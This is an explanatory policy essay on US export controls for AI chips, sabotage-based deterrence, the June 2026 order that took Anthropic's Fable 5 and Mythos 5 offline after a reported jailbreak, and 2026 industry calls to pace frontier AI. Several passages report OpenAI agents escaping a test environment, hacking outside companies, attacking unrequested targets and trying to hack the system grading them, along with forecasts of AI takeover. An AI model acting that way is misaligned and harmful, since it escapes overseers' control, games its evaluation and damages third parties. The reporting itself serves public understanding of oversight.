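In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Three months later the administration reversed the decision, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* (Becher, 2025). Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. That November, during a trade truce with Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a separate rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

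By the end of 2025 Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later told Congress that President Trump had first asked for 50% and he had countered with 15%. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* formally moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions included customer screening by the Chinese buyer and independent testing of the chips in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

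A week later a House committee backed stricter rules, voting 42 to 2 for a bill requiring licences for certain chips, despite opposition from within the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore without moving anything across a border. On 16 November 2026 BIS restricted sales to foreign data centres that could serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also required new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a licence.

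At the end of 2026, the US government is closing the rental route after approving large direct sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips.

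### Smuggling and China's progress

Smugglers have probably moved more than that in a year. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is itself a concern, because the government running the controls does not know to within a factor of ten how many chips get past them.

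The dispute over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how smuggling and renting can overlap. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that American officials suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. There was also confusion about the rules. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026) reminded exporters that foreign branches of Chinese companies had needed licences since November 2023. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such branches buy Nvidia's newest chips, though Trump officials disputed that the gap existed.

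China's models are mixed evidence about whether the controls worked. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which surprised American developers at the end of 2024, on 2,048 of the chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first rule. V3 is weak evidence about how well a well-designed control would work, because BIS had already banned those chips by the time DeepSeek published. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

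The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Iraq responded similarly to the strike on Osirak, but China had already been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before 2022. Making the chips is still difficult. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) states that China's production of advanced AI chips depends on American and allied technology, and the bill it describes would further restrict chipmaking equipment. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can say by how many months, and loopholes and policy changes have probably reduced their effect.

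### Rivalry, money and safety

Rivalry explains most of this policy. At a hearing in January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that because AI improves other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms Race*, 2026). This process, called recursive self-improvement, makes many safety researchers want a slowdown, but Mast treats it as a reason to win. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, he described the purpose of tracking exported chips as "winning the AI Arms Race".

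The chip sales of 2025 and 2026 had a third motive, commercial gain. An official who cared only about rivalry would not have approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Huang told Congress that Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States, and the government took a quarter of the proceeds.

Safety has come a distant third. The November 2026 rule does aim to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models, and officials' worries about hacking and biological weapons have grown. But the controls on China depend on who owns the chips, not on how carefully the owner trains a model. They also don't require American companies to spend any of the resulting lead on safety. A government that acts against a rival's AI for these reasons could feel freer to race at home. (In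 June 2026 the Commerce Department did use its export powers on an American developer, for different reasons.)

The controls could still be useful to someone who wants a slowdown. Chips may help governments check compliance with an agreement, and China wants better chips, so the United States could offer them if China accepts limits. Selling them for a share of the revenue gives up some of that bargaining power without getting any restraint in return.

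### Threatening to sabotage a dash for superintelligence

Some writers want governments to use the threat of force to slow everyone's AI development, including their own. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name plays on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be ruined.

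Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think, like Katzke and Futerman, that a power losing the race to superintelligence would have strong reasons to attack the leader's programme. Each power would therefore sabotage the other's attempt, starting with spying, then covert interference with training runs, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bombing as a last resort. Because each expects this, neither rushes to build superintelligence. To keep this deterrence stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build the largest data centres away from cities.

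The proposal is attractive after the failures of 1946 because it doesn't require governments to trust each other, sign a treaty or change their minds about safety. Its weakest point may be detection. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. Frontier training is visible now because it needs many thousands of chips in one place, but better methods could change that. A company that automated its research might also speed up sharply without adding buildings that rivals could detect.

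Even good spies would raise many false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a dash in any year, and spies detect 90% of real dashes but also report a dash in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would then be correct (0.045 out of 0.14). In practice, the CIA got both the fuel and the date of China's first bomb wrong even while satellites were photographing the test site.

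A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers. Under mutual assured destruction, a government has to respond only after an enemy has done something unmistakable, but to stop a rival's AI programme it would have to strike first, based on an estimate of the programme's progress. A threat to bomb a data centre on American or Chinese soil loses force if the government seems unwilling to carry it out, but seeming willing makes every other step more frightening. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

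The threshold is also unclear, because AI improves through many small steps rather than in a single unmistakable event like a nuclear explosion. Supporters can fairly reply that nuclear deterrence also survived decades of ambiguity, and that covert sabotage is much less dangerous than bombing, as Stuxnet suggests.

But covert sabotage may not gain much time. In the *AI 2040* comparison, a plan that relies on sabotaging China's programme extends the final period before AI capable of a takeover from about one year to two or three. That gain matches the more optimistic estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes. Those attacks broke machines that take years to build, whereas a developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Sabotage would have to succeed repeatedly against people who had learned to expect it. The threat seems more useful against an open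 crash programme than against a hidden or gradual one.

### The six questions

| Question | Plans to attack China's programme, 1963–64 | Israeli and American strikes, 1981–2025 | Controls on AI chips, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Kennedy and his advisers, of China | Mainly Israel, of its enemies | Security officials and Congress, against Nvidia's wishes |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | Yes, by a very long way | Yes | Yes, but not by enough to relax |
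| What did it think the technology was worth? | An "intolerable" threat at first, later a tolerable one | A threat to Israel's survival | Military and economic power |
| Could compliance be checked? | Partly, by satellites and spy planes | Only with inspectors, whom attacks could drive out | Partly, because of smuggling and rented chips |
| Who bore the cost? | Nobody, since no attack took place | Mostly the countries attacked | Chinese developers and American chip companies |
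| What happened afterwards? | China tested a bomb in October 1964 | Iraq tried harder, Syria apparently stopped, and war with Iran widened | The rules tightened, loosened and tightened again |

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, they might have to deal together with a third country or company that refused, as Kennedy sought to do with Khrushchev over China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union would not help in 1963 and 1964, at least partly because news of such talks could have damaged its standing among other communist parties. By August 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border and Moscow was threatening China's nuclear sites, but Nixon had already decided that he wanted better relations with China. Both superpowers considered using force against the programme within those six years, but at different times.

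## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, three days after launching them. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that the government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Unlike the chip controls on China, this order restrained a leading American developer. But officials wanted to keep a hacking tool away from adversaries, not to slow AI development.

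### The dispute with the Defense Department

The company and the government were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The label keeps Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. No American business had received it before, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

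Fortune (2026) dates the label to April, but other accounts put it in March. March fits better with Herrera and Nolan's account, in which relations began to recover when Anthropic released the first Mythos model in April. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems, and consulted security agencies about which organisations to choose.

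That cooperation soon became strained. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had Chinese links. When the government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access, it did so promptly, according to a person close to the lab. Even so, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

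### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

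Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

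The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials said they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. A second source, close to the company, denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

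The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter imposed a licence requirement rather than ordering a shutdown. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

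Export law also has a "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a Canadian working in California as well as a user in Canada, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The rule does not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals.

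Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Many businesses had built Fable into their own software, so Anthropic would also have needed to know the nationality of their staff and customers. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that even automated systems passing requests to the model could break the rule. If Anthropic had left the models on, it would almost certainly have broken the order within minutes.

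### Whether the government had the power

Export law has always covered more than physical goods, but nobody had applied it to the use of an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

The main difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user only sends a question and gets an answer. BIS said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought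 BIS didn't already have it.

The government could reply that access may give away the technology, since foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. It could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain the information someone needs to build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither argument convincing in this case, partly because the letter restricted the models themselves and not particular answers. In addition, the regulation that BIS cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied to all foreign nationals.

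Other emergency powers also have gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose sanctions, which already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A separate emergency order on communications technology mainly covers imports. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the Commerce Department's letter, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving a court little time to review them.

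### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed under the controls. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

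Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists Anthropic's three commitments in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or offer any hearing or appeal.

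In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- Government testers get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and shares the fixes for testing.
- It sets up teams for joint security research and provides computing power for it.
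- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but rejects more harmless requests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If the companies and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have used it to debate how severe the reported technique was.

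### What officials asked of OpenAI

During the same weeks, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

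OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

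### Security, due process or politics

Fable differed only in its safeguards from a tool that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public. Officials heard that someone had got past those safeguards within two days, and they had good reason to worry even before they knew how far the jailbreak went. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

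The evidence made public later was much less alarming. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic's safeguards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

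More than 100 security specialists and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). In their letter, quoted by SC Media, they called such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. Anthropic's narrower defence, that this jailbreak did not unlock those abilities, is more convincing.

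Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked who had made the assessment, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reported. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, either the centre changed its view or the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order.

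The choice of legal tool suggests another reason for the order. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. That makes more sense if officials were worried about spies. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this during the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

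Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would halt almost every new frontier model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with fair and clear procedures. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked for the order's factual basis, whether other models had the same abilities, and what it would take to lift the controls. Even a writer for Transformer who had backed "every serious attempt" at reviewable oversight of AI called export control the "least answerable instrument" available.

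Others suspected that the administration issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official saying those words about the company. The White House denied any link between the order and the contract dispute.

The request to OpenAI is the best evidence that the order to Anthropic was not purely a vendetta, because officials restricted a company they got on with as soon as it had a model of similar power, though they may have done so partly to look consistent. But OpenAI got a month of discussions and a request, while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline. Most plausibly, the security concern was real and the earlier quarrels made officials quicker to compel the company. A government with the same information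 and more trust in Anthropic might have asked for a few days' pause while somebody checked the report.

Anthropic could have offered that pause itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". That is easy to say in hindsight, and a company that withdraws a product whenever an official asks lets the government block products without evidence. But a short voluntary pause would probably have harmed Anthropic less than eighteen days of controls, and it would have fitted the company's public position on safety.

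### Access and training

The government went from a telephone call to a worldwide shutdown in nine hours. Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application does. In a future emergency, an administration convinced of a danger can act long before Congress passes a law, but it can also act that fast on a mistaken report.

The order restricted access to two finished models and set no limit on training. Anthropic could still develop a successor, and its American employees could still use Fable and Mythos in their research. The bar on foreign employees might have slowed that research if it had lasted. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem and, over time, drive away foreign talent. That would be a crude way to slow AI development, since how much it slowed each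 company would depend on where its researchers were born.

Even this limit proved hard to keep in place. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that a lasting restriction would be bad news for American technology companies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the limit also clashed with Trump's own programme to sell American AI abroad. French and British politicians complained about depending on technology that another country could switch off. These objections came within days, over two models from one company. A real slowdown would affect every leading developer for months or years, so its supporters would face the same pressure for much longer.

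| Question | The order to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Security officials, after warnings from Amazon and other companies | Two White House offices |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | Yes, an official said no other model on the market had passed Mythos | Yes, it saw GPT-5.6 as another model of that class |
| What did it think the technology was worth? | A valuable export and a dangerous hacking tool | The same |
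| Could compliance be checked? | Easily, because anyone could see that the models were offline | Yes, because the government approved the customers |
| Who bore the cost? | Anthropic and its customers, including people defending computer systems | OpenAI and the customers who had to wait |
| What happened afterwards? | The government lifted the controls after 18 days, with conditions | General release about two weeks later |

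Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Kessler warned in testimony, according to S&P Global, that BIS could restrict the models of any developer that ignored the voluntary testing. Biotechnology companies followed voluntary rules in the 1970s partly because Congress was threatening to regulate them, and the threat from BIS is much more immediate.

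The order may also make AI developers less candid with the government about their models, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned in Nolan's report. A slowdown for safety would depend on that candour, because developers are usually the first to see a dangerous capability. A company has a strong reason to keep quiet if it expects that privately warning the government would lead to a 90-minute deadline for itself and no restrictions on its competitors.

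## The call to slow frontier AI in 2026 and the response in Washington

The June order showed how fast the US government could take two finished models off the market. Over the following months, people who build such models asked the government to help with the harder task of slowing the whole industry, including their own companies. By early December 2026, President Trump had signed a voluntary agreement with the heads of six companies, but no federal law limited the pace of frontier AI.

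### What the companies' own people asked for

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors with little human oversight. Sceptics noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before, as Scientific American reported, and that a startling warning could also be good business strategy.

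On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This made the sceptics' position harder to defend. Supporters of an AI slowdown could now point to a failure that had already happened, whereas Niels Bohr and the Franck group had asked governments to act on a forecast.

A week later, employees of competing AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies endorsed it.

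The signers wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably helped rivals to sign together, but it also meant that a government could fully agree with them without slowing development.

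In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a large group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but he also admitted that similar, milder incidents had happened at his own company.

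His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let embedded evaluators check its safety practices, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

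Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. When others first called for a pause in 2023, models could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Models now show many of the failures researchers need to understand, and he thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger. This is close to the "crunch time" argument that a slowdown helps only if it comes late enough.

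Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI, responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. The heads of four leading developers were now on record in favour of going slower, which nuclear physicists could not have said of the people who controlled the weapons programme.

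### What the White House offered

On 14 September, a day or two after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he met the companies' leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he had adopted for AI. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

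The accord runs to about a page, plus signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its operative text. Each company that trains and releases frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking systems "in unintended ways";
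2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. But the four layers set no limit on training and no capability level at which a company must stop. Each company finds its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and the government gets no power to test a model or punish a breach. Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

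A deeper problem is that the accord's opening declaration makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Amodei and the letter's signers were worried about the speed of the whole industry, which no company can control by auditing itself. A developer could follow all four layers and still feel forced to train its next model as fast as its rivals.

The accord could still do some good, because an outside auditor and a board committee will produce written warnings that executives can't easily claim they never saw. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. The accord also leaves room for legal requirements. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a clause stating that, over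 time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That morning, Trump had vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

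Trump's statements on AI kept shifting through the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

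In about two months, the president went from denying the danger to accepting that somebody should manage it. The incidents and the executives' warnings probably both contributed. But he had not changed his position on the pace of development. In June, officials had acted within hours because they had a named product, a specific hacking risk and a company they distrusted. No single company is responsible for the risk from the industry's overall speed, and there is no obvious day on which to act.

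### Congress and the leaked draft

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress moved slowly on AI in 2026. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

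The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with support from both parties, was the most important of the bills for frontier developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. These rules would give the government much more information about the industry but would not slow it directly.

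The bill also raised the question of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI. Companies dislike following several sets of rules, while safety advocates fear losing the only binding rules that exist. An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). That month, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

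In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

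Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could certify themselves, so companies might choose the most lenient one. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security and automated AI research.

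Anthropic's experience in June probably explains much of this, since it gave the company good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But the draft protected companies from hasty officials so thoroughly that it would have made a slowdown almost impossible. The danger from recursive self-improvement builds up over several generations of models, perhaps without any one of them ever posing an "imminent" risk to 50 people.

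Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to turn into legal language. He said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a bill a company hands to Congress becomes a starting point for bargaining. This objection is hard to dismiss, because lawmakers are unlikely to demand more of an industry than its most safety-minded member has asked for in private.

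### Amodei's outline of a law

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
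2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, and also training and internal use, through a well-defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
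5. The law moderates how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle alone goes well beyond the October draft, because it would let an agency stop a training run inside a company without first winning in court. Amodei also now wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could add to, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with that law.

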